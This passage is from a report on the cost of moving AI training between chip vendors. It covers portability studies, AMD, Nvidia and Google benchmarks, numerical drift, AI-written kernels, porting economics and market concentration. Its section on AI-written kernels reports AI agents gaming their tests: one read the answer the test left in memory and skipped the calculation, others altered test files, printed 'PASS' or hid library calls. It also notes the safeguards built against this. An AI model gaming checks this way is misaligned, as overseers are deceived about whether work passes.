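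A single training run can use chips from more than one vendor. BAAI's FlagScale has supported training on a mix of Nvidia GPUs and chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX since late 2023. In 2025 a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described H2, a system tested with a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of several types, and reported throughput no lower than on single-type clusters. A mixed cluster can therefore be worthwhile for someone who already owns different chips, if the work is divided carefully among them. But a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 200,000 or more GPUs, far more than the H2 test used, and a test of speed does not show that a mixed cluster can train stably for months.

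Post-training is easier to divide, because much of it consists of generating attempts at tasks. One vendor's chips can generate the attempts while another's update the model, with only text, scores and fresh copies of the parameters passing between them. DeepInfer's support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips suits this arrangement. Numerical agreement matters here too, because training may go wrong if the two sets of chips assign different probabilities to the same answer. In DeepInfer's October release, the two features that guarantee identical results from repeated runs worked only on Nvidia's chips.

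## What does moving a training run to another vendor's chips cost, and are AI systems making it cheaper?

Users of DeepSeek's Ascend libraries find the rewriting already done for them, but few other developers who change vendors do. Several teams have tried to measure how much work remains. Their results are easy to misread, because code that runs on a new chip may still be slow, and a cluster that runs it fast in a short test may be unable to keep going for weeks. The switching cost depends on speed and reliability as well as on whether the code runs.

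### Functions that fail or slow down

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, made what they believed was the first attempt to measure how well machine-learning frameworks move between types of hardware. They tested single functions because a failure partway through a program hides any later ones. For each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, they took the 20 most-used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the usage ranking. After exclusions, 63 to 65 functions per framework remained. They ran each framework's own tests for those functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3.

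| Framework | Functions that passed every test on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

On the TPU, 17 per cent of the PyTorch functions failed completely and 27 per cent failed some of their tests. Popular functions were no more reliable than obscure ones. JAX, which Google designed alongside its TPUs, rarely failed on any of the chips.

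Among the PyTorch functions with valid timings on both chips, about 81 per cent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. The most extreme ratios came from functions that finish almost instantly on the GPU. Sorting, for example, took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, a factor of about 6,000, while a convolution took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU. That pattern suggests a fixed overhead, such as compilation, which a training run incurs only once over many thousands of steps. The slowdowns are therefore a poor guide to the speed of a long run. The failures matter more, since a model that needs a missing function can't train at all until someone supplies it. Both sets of numbers are out of date, as the study used a version of PyTorch from 2022.

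In a later experiment, Abraham and Okoli (2026), in *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture*, tried to measure how much speed is lost by giving up one vendor's special features. They wrote small kernels twice, once with such features and once with only the operations that all GPUs share. On an Nvidia T4, the neutral matrix multiplication was 26 per cent faster, but it reached only 0.91 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia's cuBLAS library reaches about 8 trillion on the same chip. Giving up the special features did not slow it because neither version was well optimised. A neutral kernel that adds up a long list of numbers ran at 62.5 per cent of the speed of the Nvidia-specific version because it could not use an instruction that lets threads swap values directly. On an Apple M1, the same restriction reduced speed by about 2 per cent.

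Physicists at four American national laboratories have spent several years moving particle-physics code to portable systems such as SYCL and Kokkos. *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (Atif, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these systems was best for everything. With one older compiler, a simple shared counter ran 35 times slower than in CUDA, though newer versions came much closer to CUDA's speed. Code that Kokkos built for one generation of Nvidia chips had to be rebuilt to run on the next. AI developers should have an easier time because transformers are more regular than physics code, but they would also have to build and test every version.

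### AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's H100 in 2024

AMD's MI300X did not outperform the H100 at training, despite having better specifications. Its 16-bit peak is 1,307 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, and it has more than twice the memory. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months finding out why it did not perform better.

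The first tests were matrix multiplications in the sizes that Meta had used to train a Llama model. The H100 delivered about 720 trillion operations per second, or 73 per cent of its peak. The MI300X delivered about 620 trillion, or 47 per cent. The MI300X reached that speed only with a special software build by a senior AMD engineer, which needed about 60 commands and took five hours to compile. AMD's public release was slower.

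They then trained four models on single servers, using only four layers of the largest. With AMD's public software, the MI300X lost on all four. Just before publication, AMD sent an experimental build, and with it the MI300X beat both the H100 and the newer H200 on the two Llama models in 16-bit arithmetic. It still lost to the H100 on the other two models.

One of the two models it lost on was Mistral 7B, whose attention step covers only a sliding window of recent text. PyTorch had a feature that generated fast kernels for such attention variants. It had worked on Nvidia's GPUs since August 2024 but was still full of bugs on AMD's. With the public software, Nvidia's chips ran models of this kind more than 2.5 times as fast as AMD's. A developer who ports one design may therefore have to pay for more porting work when its researchers change the design, which they do often.

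With two servers instead of one, the H100 was 10 to 25 per cent faster than the MI300X. Better software could not have closed the whole gap, because two MI300X chips in the same server could exchange only 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 450 for two H100s.

The engineering work is harder to express as a percentage. For a couple of months in 2024, AMD's standard attention kernel ran at less than 20 trillion operations per second, and nobody at AMD noticed until a user filed a bug report. AMD fixed another fault internally in May, but the fix did not reach the public until October. AMD's communication library team had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips, while Nvidia's could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues concluded that the MI300X was cheaper to own than the H100 but gave less training for the money on public software, a result that AMD's custom builds could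 reverse.

### Training results in 2025 and 2026

The best public comparison since then is MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how long a complete system takes to train a model to a set quality, so a faster kernel doesn't improve the result if it spoils the learning. In June 2026, MLCommons added a pre-training test based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in the suite (MLCommons, 2026).

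AMD entered the training tests for the first time in 2025. Its MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning a language model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. Fine-tuning is a short, light kind of post-training, and by then the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. In June 2026 AMD entered three tests: fine-tuning, pre-training an 8-billion-parameter language model, and training an image generator (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*). For the image generator, AMD submitted its first result from more than one server.

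AMD's entries in the next round, in November 2026, were still far from frontier training. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the largest AMD system had 128 chips and that AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-V3 or the new reinforcement-learning test. Nvidia's largest system had 10,240 chips.

Google did much better with Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. The DeepSeek-V3 times below come from Hardwareluxx and from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*.

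| Chips | Google Ironwood | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | no entry listed | 8.03 minutes |
| 2,048 | 5.03 minutes | no entry listed |
| 4,096 | 2.62 minutes | no entry listed |
| 8,192 | 1.70 minutes | 1.53 minutes |
| 10,240 | no entry listed | 1.38 minutes |

With 8,192 chips each, Google's system took about 11 per cent longer than Nvidia's. Google advertises a scaling efficiency of 96 per cent, which holds up to 4,096 chips. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 chips made the run only 2.96 times as fast with four times as many chips, an efficiency of 74 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 also lost efficiency at this size, running about 5.2 times as fast on 8,192 chips as on 1,024, with eight times as many chips.

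So a large TPU system can train a current kind of model almost as fast as Nvidia's best widely deployed chip. But Google's engineers tuned this entry on their own chips with their own compiler. The result doesn't show what an outside team with years of PyTorch and CUDA code would have to spend to reach that speed.

A rival also has to catch up while NVIDIA keeps getting faster. In June, NVIDIA needed 2.02 minutes for the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on 8,192 GB300 chips, and by November it needed 1.53 minutes on the same number of chips. Hardwareluxx puts the gain from software tuning in the November round at 20 to 85 per cent for NVIDIA, depending on the model, and about 20 per cent for AMD.

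Amazon's Trainium is the hardest to judge. Hardwareluxx's list of the largest systems in the November round includes no Trainium chip, and the companies that use Trainium publish little data that could be used to calculate utilisation. Anthropic said in late 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Amazon's software for it. A company with such engineers can evidently move to Trainium, but neither Anthropic nor Amazon has disclosed the cost.

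### Keeping a cluster running

Google's run on 8,192 chips used about 230 chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours for pre-training the real model on an older Nvidia chip. MLPerf is therefore almost useless as a test of endurance. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues give for large GPU clusters, 8,192 chips would have a hardware failure about once every six hours, so a run of under two minutes would nearly always finish before one occurred.

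Chip failures slow a long training run in ways that kernel benchmarks don't measure. The time lost to each failure depends on how much work the cluster has done since its last saved state and how quickly the software can get it running again. If a chip fails every three hours, as happened during Meta's Llama 3 training, and each failure wastes five minutes, the run loses about 3 per cent of its time. If each failure wastes half an hour, because the new vendor's tools are slow to find the broken chip or the network is slow to recover, the loss is 17 per cent.

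Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs for years, so its stack has passed this test inside the company. There is less public evidence for AMD. In November 2025 Zyphra, an American start-up, announced that it had pre-trained ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model, on 1,024 MI300X chips. That is far more persuasive than a benchmark, but a frontier run needs a cluster a few hundred times that size.

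*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Helios, AMD's first system to link 72 chips in one rack, was having reliability problems with the connections at the back of the rack in July 2026. It also reports that the main complaint of AMD's software engineers was that their own test clusters were too small and kept moving between cloud providers.

### Why the numbers never quite match

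As on a mixed cluster, the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding, so even a perfect port gives slightly different results. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. Most kernels avoid errors this large by adding in 32 bits, where the same problem first appears near 16.8 million, but tiny differences remain.

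The order depends on the tile size, the number of cores and the pattern in which chips exchange their results, all of which change when a run moves to other hardware. Training repeats the calculation many thousands of times and starts each step from the last one's result, so two runs with the same data and settings gradually diverge. This is usually harmless and also happens between two Nvidia clusters of different sizes, but it means engineers can't check a port by looking for identical numbers.

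The team can train a smaller model on both kinds of chip and see whether the error falls along much the same curve. They then test the finished models for the same abilities. These trial runs use computing time on both clusters, and the team has to repeat at least some of them after a major change to the compiler or the kernels.

Low-precision arithmetic makes the comparison harder. Nvidia's four-bit format uses one scaling factor for every 16 numbers. Shan and colleagues explain that AMD's MI355X supports a different four-bit format, with one coarser factor for every 32 numbers. Moving a training recipe built around Nvidia's format to that chip would mean changing the arithmetic and checking that the model still learned as well. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, supports Nvidia's format too.

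The expensive part of a move is telling harmless numerical drift from a fault. Before March 2026, DeepSeek's R1 model scored almost zero on a standard set of school mathematics problems when it was spread over several AMD servers in one particular way. With a single feature switched off, it scored above 95 per cent. In a later case, Shan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 94 to about 80 per cent, but only when the system handled 64 requests at once. AMD attributed this to unusual numerical cases in its kernels and had not fixed it by July. These faults occurred in inference, where a test with known answers can expose them. A similar fault in training would affect the model's parameters, and the first sign might be that the model learns a little less than it should. Patel and colleagues encountered something close to this in 2024, when bugs in AMD's version of a PyTorch attention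 feature kept models from learning properly.

### Kernels written by AI

Writing and tuning kernels for a new chip has always required specialists, who are scarce. Language models now do some of this work, but they have been better at writing correct kernels than fast ones.

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in early 2025, became the usual benchmark for AI-written kernels. Its 250 tasks range from single operations to complete small networks. In each, the model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster version that runs on Nvidia GPUs. The test compares the two programs' outputs on a few random inputs, then measures speed. Without repeated feedback, the best models at the time produced a kernel that was both correct and at least as fast as PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of tasks. The tasks leave out the backward pass, so success on them is not enough for training.

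MultiKernelBench, also from 2025, extended the idea to 285 tasks on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The models did considerably worse on platforms with less public code to learn from. This makes it less likely that AI will quickly fill the gaps in a young software stack, because the platforms that most need new kernels have the fewest public examples. Giving the models relevant sample kernels for the target chip helped.

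By the end of 2025, systems that let a model test its code and try again had largely solved the correctness problem on such tests. Meta reported that its KernelEvolve system produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks and for 160 PyTorch operators on each of Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's own MTIA chips. It also reported that the system cut weeks of work to hours, and that many of the kernels in its products ran faster than PyTorch's. These are Meta's claims about its own system, and its most important products for this purpose are recommendation models, which differ from large language models. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* describes a system designed to put coverage before speed. It wrote 481 PyTorch operators for MTIA that passed more than 20,000 tests, which gives a new chip a working backend but leaves much of the tuning to do.

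Claims about speed have been less reliable. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside engineers found that some of the kernels didn't work as advertised, and that one with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was three times slower than the original. The system had found a flaw in the test program that let some kernels read the correct answer the test had left in memory and skip the calculation. Sakana acknowledged the problem, revised its claims, and later that year published a stricter benchmark that included backward passes.

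Agents in other projects keep gaming their tests in the same way. AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, has a mode that discards any changes it makes to the test files. A companion tool checks for code that simply prints "PASS" and for kernels with hidden calls to one of AMD's existing libraries. Shan and colleagues found that a good part of the engineering in these projects goes into preventing such tricks. With the safeguards in place, the gains are real but modest. In one case, GEAK rewrote a type of matrix multiplication on the MI355X and made a whole inference workload about 22 per cent faster. On the matrix multiplications of mixture-of-experts models, the gains stalled at around 10 per cent.

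AI agents may save more on the tedious work around the kernels. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said he used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD's chips. A SemiAnalysis team of two or three engineers used agents to find and fix faults in new models on several kinds of hardware at once. Shan and colleagues say so small a group could not have done this a few months earlier. Both examples concern inference, and nobody has published a comparable account of agents moving a frontier pre-training run, where mistakes may take weeks to show and repeating the work costs far more.

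Agents also need chips to test their code on, and an engineer supervising many agents needs dozens at a time. SemiAnalysis reports that in mid-2026 AMD had less than a tenth of Nvidia's capacity for this kind of internal work. Nvidia can also use the same tools. Hardwareluxx mentions coding agents as one source of the November gains in MLPerf, where Nvidia improved at least as much as AMD. AI is making it cheaper to get code running on a new chip, but it has not clearly narrowed the difference in training speed.

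### When the move pays

A cheaper chip can be a bad bargain if the software wastes enough of it. For a given amount of useful arithmetic,

**relative cost = (1 − discount) × Nvidia's utilisation / the other chip's utilisation**

where the discount is how much less the other chip costs per unit of peak speed, with power and buildings included. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the discount is 30 per cent, Nvidia's chips reach 40 per cent utilisation, and the run would cost $500 million on them.

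| Utilisation on the other chip | Cost per useful FLOP compared with Nvidia | Cost of the same run |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% more | $560 million |
| 28% | the same | $500 million |
| 35% | 20% less | $400 million |
| 40% | 30% less | $350 million |

The move breaks even at 28 per cent, excluding the cost of the port itself. In the 2024 tests, the MI300X reached 47 per cent of its peak speed in matrix multiplication, and the H100 reached 73 per cent. On that measure alone, AMD's chip had to be about 35 per cent cheaper per unit of peak speed to match the H100's cost for the same work.

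Downtime also affects the saving. If the other cluster reached 35 per cent utilisation while running but lost an extra tenth of its time to failures, its effective utilisation would be 31.5 per cent and the saving would fall from $100 million to about $56 million.

Porting is largely a fixed cost, because engineers have to write and check the same kernels whether the run uses 1,000 chips or 100,000. Suppose the port costs $30 million in salaries, test hardware and trial runs, and the other chip then reaches 35 per cent, which saves the developer 20 per cent on computing. The developer would need to spend more than $150 million on Nvidia-priced computing before the move pays for itself. A company with a $10 million budget would save only $2 million on computing, so it would do better to stay on Nvidia chips unless someone else has already published a working port.

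AI tools can change both the cost of the port and chip utilisation. If they halved the cost of the port, the threshold would fall to $75 million, which matters most to mid-sized developers. For the $500 million run, better kernels are worth more than a cheaper port, because raising utilisation from 25 to 35 per cent turns a $60 million loss into a $100 million saving.

Some of the fixed cost recurs with every generation of hardware. AMD's MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD and its customers need new kernels and another round of tests, while Nvidia's Rubin stays close to its predecessor, Blackwell. Porting can also delay training. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will grow by about half in the three months that a difficult port might take.

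Large developers recover these costs first, and they can also negotiate discounts that smaller companies don't get. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta shares in return for large orders. Shan and colleagues calculate that if both companies buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares would be worth about 105 per cent of what the chips cost. On those terms, the two companies could afford even poor utilisation.

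## Does portable software loosen the hold of a few vendors on AI compute?

AMD's share offers to OpenAI and Meta suggest that a rival can win very large orders if it compensates the buyer for weaker software. The buyer's code must also be able to run on the rival's chips, because a developer that could run only CUDA code would have little use for cheap AMD chips. Few other developers can bargain on this scale. How much portable software helps the others depends on who designs the chips, who owns them and who makes their parts.

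### Chip designers

The most complete public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates each large designer's sales in H100-equivalents. Adding up its quarterly estimates to September 2025 gives Nvidia about 64 per cent of the capacity sold by the five designers it tracks, Google 17 per cent, Amazon 9, AMD 6 and Huawei between 3 and 4. Google's share has since grown a little. At the end of 2025 its TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the capacity sold worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

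A chart of the running total exaggerates the decline in Nvidia's share because it starts at 100 per cent in early 2022. Epoch's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, at the end of that year for Google and in 2024 for the other three, so Nvidia was the only company in the data for most of 2022, even though Google had already been using TPUs for years.

A fairer comparison starts in 2024, when the estimates cover all five companies, and looks at new sales instead of the running total.

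| Designer | Share of capacity sold, January–March 2024 | July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62% | 61% |
| Google | 13% | 20% |
| Amazon | 14% | 10% |
| AMD | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% |

Total sales roughly quadrupled between these two quarters, and Nvidia kept its share. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. The index was about 4,250 for the first quarter in the table and 4,280 for the second. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

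Small differences in the table mean little because Epoch AI puts the typical error for a single chip at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. The estimates also leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, though Epoch AI believes there are far fewer of these than of Google's or Amazon's.

Google and Amazon made their chips mainly for their own data centres, so through 2025 an outside developer could rent a TPU or a Trainium chip but not buy one. A company outside China that wanted to own its accelerators had two large suppliers, Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia accounted for about 91 per cent of the capacity those two sold in early 2024 and 92 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. AMD's training software improved considerably over that period, as its first MLPerf results show, with no visible effect on Nvidia's share. An effect may still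 come, since large buyers order long before delivery.

### Owners of chips

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63 per cent of the world's total at the start of 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American owners, although this excludes smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

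Most leading AI developers rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. Among the large independent developers, only xAI owned most of the compute it used, and SpaceX has since acquired xAI.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The five best-equipped developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers, and many other users.

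That leaves plenty of compute that other developers could in principle rent, but the largest renters' compute is growing faster than the total supply. In a simple illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, expand a third faster than the total each year, and have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, and money or chips could run out first.

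The choice of chip also affects how many companies a developer can rent from. Nvidia sells to almost everyone. The five largest data-centre companies brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's other customers were growing faster. In Epoch's data to the end of 2025, Google owned every TPU and Amazon owned every Trainium chip. A developer that moved its training from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs therefore went from a chip that dozens of clouds offered to one that a single company owned. This has begun to change in 2026, with Anthropic planning to buy a large number of TPUs for itself.

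### Makers of fabrication and memory

All the main AI chip designers outside China depend on the same few manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chip maker, controls about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, using a process called CoWoS that places both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

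Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers, the silicon from which processors are cut. Phones and computers used most of the other wafers. An AI chip designer that needed more wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, but for HBM it was competing almost only with other AI chip designers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for packaging, 80 to 85 per cent, after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025.

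Memory has been the tighter limit since then. All three HBM makers have practically sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. HBM's share of the four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch.

Portable software does little to loosen the hold of a few vendors on AI compute. A developer can move a training run from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, but both companies get packaging and memory from the same suppliers. While those suppliers are sold out, a larger share for AMD mostly means a smaller share for another customer. Software can still get more work out of existing chips.

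### Training without Nvidia outside China

Google is the clearest proof that a frontier developer can train models without CUDA. It trained the first Gemini models, released in 2023, on two generations of TPUs. It used JAX together with Pathways, an in-house system that lets one program direct chips in several data centres. JAX is open source and also runs on Nvidia's GPUs, but Gemini did not depend on that portability. Google designed the chips, wrote their compiler backend, built the network and employed people who could repair any of them. It had been working on TPUs for about a decade.

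Apple came closer to a test of portable software. It trained the larger of its 2024 language models on 8,192 TPUv4 chips rented from Google, using its own open-source framework, AXLearn, which is built on JAX and XLA and can run on GPUs or TPUs. Google had already written a compiler for the TPU, so Apple did not have to. The cluster had roughly a seventh of the peak speed of the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B that year, so the run was substantial but well below the frontier.

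Anthropic uses more kinds of chips than any other leading developer. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, which also rented Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs elsewhere. In April 2026 it signed an expanded agreement with Amazon, with the aim of bringing one gigawatt of Trainium capacity online that year. But Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that Anthropic does not disclose which chips it used to train which Claude model. Its engineers' work on Trainium kernels suggests a dedicated stack built jointly with Amazon, more than finished code moved from one chip to another. The amount of code its three platforms share is not public.

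Amazon also trains on its own Trainium chips, though not exclusively. Epoch data cited by Ríos and colleagues list both Trainium and Nvidia hardware for Amazon's language model Nova Pro.

ZAYA1, which Zyphra trained on AMD's MI300X, is the best example of what a small company can do with software that others have made portable. Zyphra used AMD's version of PyTorch on a cluster in IBM's cloud and wrote some kernels itself. The model has 8.3 billion parameters, of which about 760 million are active for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, even 20 trillion training tokens would require only about 9 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than 5,000 times as high. Communication and hardware failures are much easier to manage in a run of ZAYA1's size than in one of Grok 4's size.

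So far, 2026 has brought OpenAI mainly contracts. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, adds up the deals whose size the companies have disclosed in gigawatts. OpenAI has contracted for 26 gigawatts, of which 10 are Nvidia systems, 6 are AMD's and 10 will use a custom Broadcom chip that has not yet shipped in volume. Anthropic's disclosed total is 6 gigawatts, 5 of them without Nvidia chips. In these deals, both companies have contracted for more capacity from other vendors than from Nvidia. Air Street Press warns that contracted capacity is not the same as a training run, and much of it may go to inference.

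Meta has ordered AMD chips, rents capacity from Google and designs its own MTIA accelerators, but Nvidia still supplies most of its compute. The public evidence about Meta and OpenAI consists largely of purchases and rental deals, and does not establish that either company has trained a frontier model without Nvidia. Portable software is hard to separate from an in-house stack at the companies where Triton and PyTorch began, because they employ people who can extend that software to a new chip. Even with portable software, OpenAI's custom chip will need its own backend.

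In these cases, the developers with the largest runs relied most on specialists in one chip. Apple and Zyphra, whose runs were smaller, relied more on portable frameworks. A frontier developer will tolerate little waste on a cluster that costs billions of dollars, so it has good reason to write its own kernels even where portable ones already work.

### What models and papers reveal about their chips

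It is difficult to find out which chips developers outside the largest companies use. Ríos and colleagues, from Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, examined the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, in May 2026. Their program read each model's description page and any linked paper or code repository. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41 per cent, and no sign of any vendor for more than 40 per cent. Nvidia therefore appeared in at least two-thirds of the models for which the program found signs of any vendor.

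The method may overstate Nvidia's share. It treats CUDA in a model's code as strong evidence that the model was trained on Nvidia chips, and it can stop searching once it finds strong evidence. But PyTorch programs also use the name `cuda` for AMD's GPUs, so the program could count a model trained on AMD's MI300X chips as an Nvidia model. A developer may also mention CUDA only because users are likely to run the finished model on an Nvidia card.

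Other vendors' counts have similar problems. The program treats OpenVINO and Core ML as strong signs of Intel and Apple hardware, although developers use both mainly to run finished models. It also links a JAX function for coordinating several machines to TPUs, although the function works with Nvidia's GPUs too. All these signals are better evidence of which chips the published code supports than of which chips trained the model. Data on supported chips may also be useful for studying how far software ties users to Nvidia, but it isn't a count of training runs.

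The audit also gives a small model the same weight as a very large one, and it covers only models that anyone can download, which excludes Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's main models. Epoch's database has training hardware for just 38 per cent of the notable closed models it lists. Ríos and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training chips are becoming more diverse. But their count covers a single point in time, so the evidence for that trend has to come from Epoch's records and press reports.

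Trends in research papers differ from those in chip sales. Air Street Press counts mentions of accelerators in published papers and projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91 per cent of those mentions in 2026. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly double in this projection, but only from 251 to 472. TPU mentions fall by 7 per cent, even though Google's share of the world's compute is growing.

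Nvidia accounts for 91 per cent of mentions but 61 per cent of new capacity, probably because a few companies use most of the non-Nvidia chips and publish little about them. Nearly everyone else still learns on Nvidia hardware. As a result, a company that wants to train models on another chip has to recruit from a workforce that mostly knows CUDA, and researchers will keep publishing new methods that work first on Nvidia's GPUs.

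### Who gains when code can move

A developer can benefit from portable software without leaving Nvidia. Every improvement in a rival chip's utilisation lowers the most a buyer should pay for Nvidia's, by the break-even calculation in the previous section. A large customer can show Nvidia that its software runs on a rival chip and ask for a discount. Air Street Press sees this motive in the developers' contracts and describes custom chips as a source of future leverage. Nvidia doesn't publish what individual customers pay, so outsiders can't measure how much the threat is worth.

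A customer's threat to leave Nvidia is weak when chips are scarce. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes to other customers, it has little reason to offer a discount to one that might leave. AMD cannot quickly make enough chips to take over a large share of Nvidia's orders, because memory and packaging limit its output too.

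In a shortage, portability is more useful for finding capacity than for lowering its price. Anthropic has combined Amazon's Trainium chips with Google's TPUs, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year in total. A developer tied to one vendor could have used only some of this capacity. But the payment is larger than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025, and a developer without that much money could not have made the same deal, however portable its code.

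Portability also benefits the companies that own data centres. If Amazon can run its customers' PyTorch programs well on Trainium, it needs fewer GPUs and can keep some of the profit that would have gone to Nvidia. Customers get a share of the saving only if Amazon lowers its prices, which it will do if they can easily go elsewhere. Portable software helps them switch chips within one cloud, but a customer that wants to change clouds still has to transfer its data, set up its security and monitoring again, and find another provider with a free cluster of the right size.

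Google may gain the most from portable software. TorchTPU, its project to run ordinary PyTorch programs on TPUs, would open those chips to developers who have never learned JAX. That would weaken CUDA's hold, but it would also make TPU customers more dependent on Google, which already owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and trains a leading model. A rival developer that rents TPUs pays a competitor and relies on it for future supply, as Anthropic already does.

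Portable software can also benefit Nvidia. Developers who write their kernels in Triton get good speed on Nvidia's GPUs, and the compiler can handle part of the work of adapting those kernels to the next Nvidia generation. They could move to another vendor, but may never do so if the other backends arrive later or run more slowly. For example, PyTorch's attention feature was portable in principle, but AMD had trouble with it in 2024. For months it worked properly only on Nvidia's GPUs, which gave developers who adopted it early a new reason to stay with Nvidia.

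This effect should weaken when other vendors' backends are released at the same time as Nvidia's. DeepSeek has moved in that direction by supporting Nvidia and Huawei chips through similar interfaces. Outside China, no leading developer has published a comparable set of training libraries for two vendors' chips. Large companies have written such code for their own use but kept it private, so rivals can't benefit from it.

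Smaller developers stand to benefit most from published ports because they cannot recover the fixed cost of making their own. Zyphra, for example, benefited from AMD's build of PyTorch. More competition among suppliers of clusters of around a thousand chips could lower the price of mid-sized training runs, post-training and research. It would help a newcomer at the frontier much less, because frontier training needs a few hundred thousand chips in one system. Almost all owners of such systems are large cloud companies or AI developers, and they have already promised much of the capacity to existing tenants.

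### What competition authorities have found

France has gone furthest in examining CUDA as a competition problem. In September 2023, its competition authority made a surprise inspection of a company in the graphics-card sector. The authority did not name the company at the time, but press reports identified it as Nvidia.

In 2024 the authority published an opinion on competition in generative AI. In a passage reprinted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia could face antitrust charges in France*, the authority listed price fixing, production limits, unfair contract terms and discrimination as potential risks from chip suppliers. It was also concerned about the sector's dependence on CUDA, which it called the only software "100% compatible" with the GPUs that accelerated computing now needs. That description fits existing CUDA programs and libraries better than new code, since Nvidia's GPUs also run kernels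 written in Triton, OpenCL or SYCL. The opinion covers the whole sector and does not find that Nvidia broke the law.

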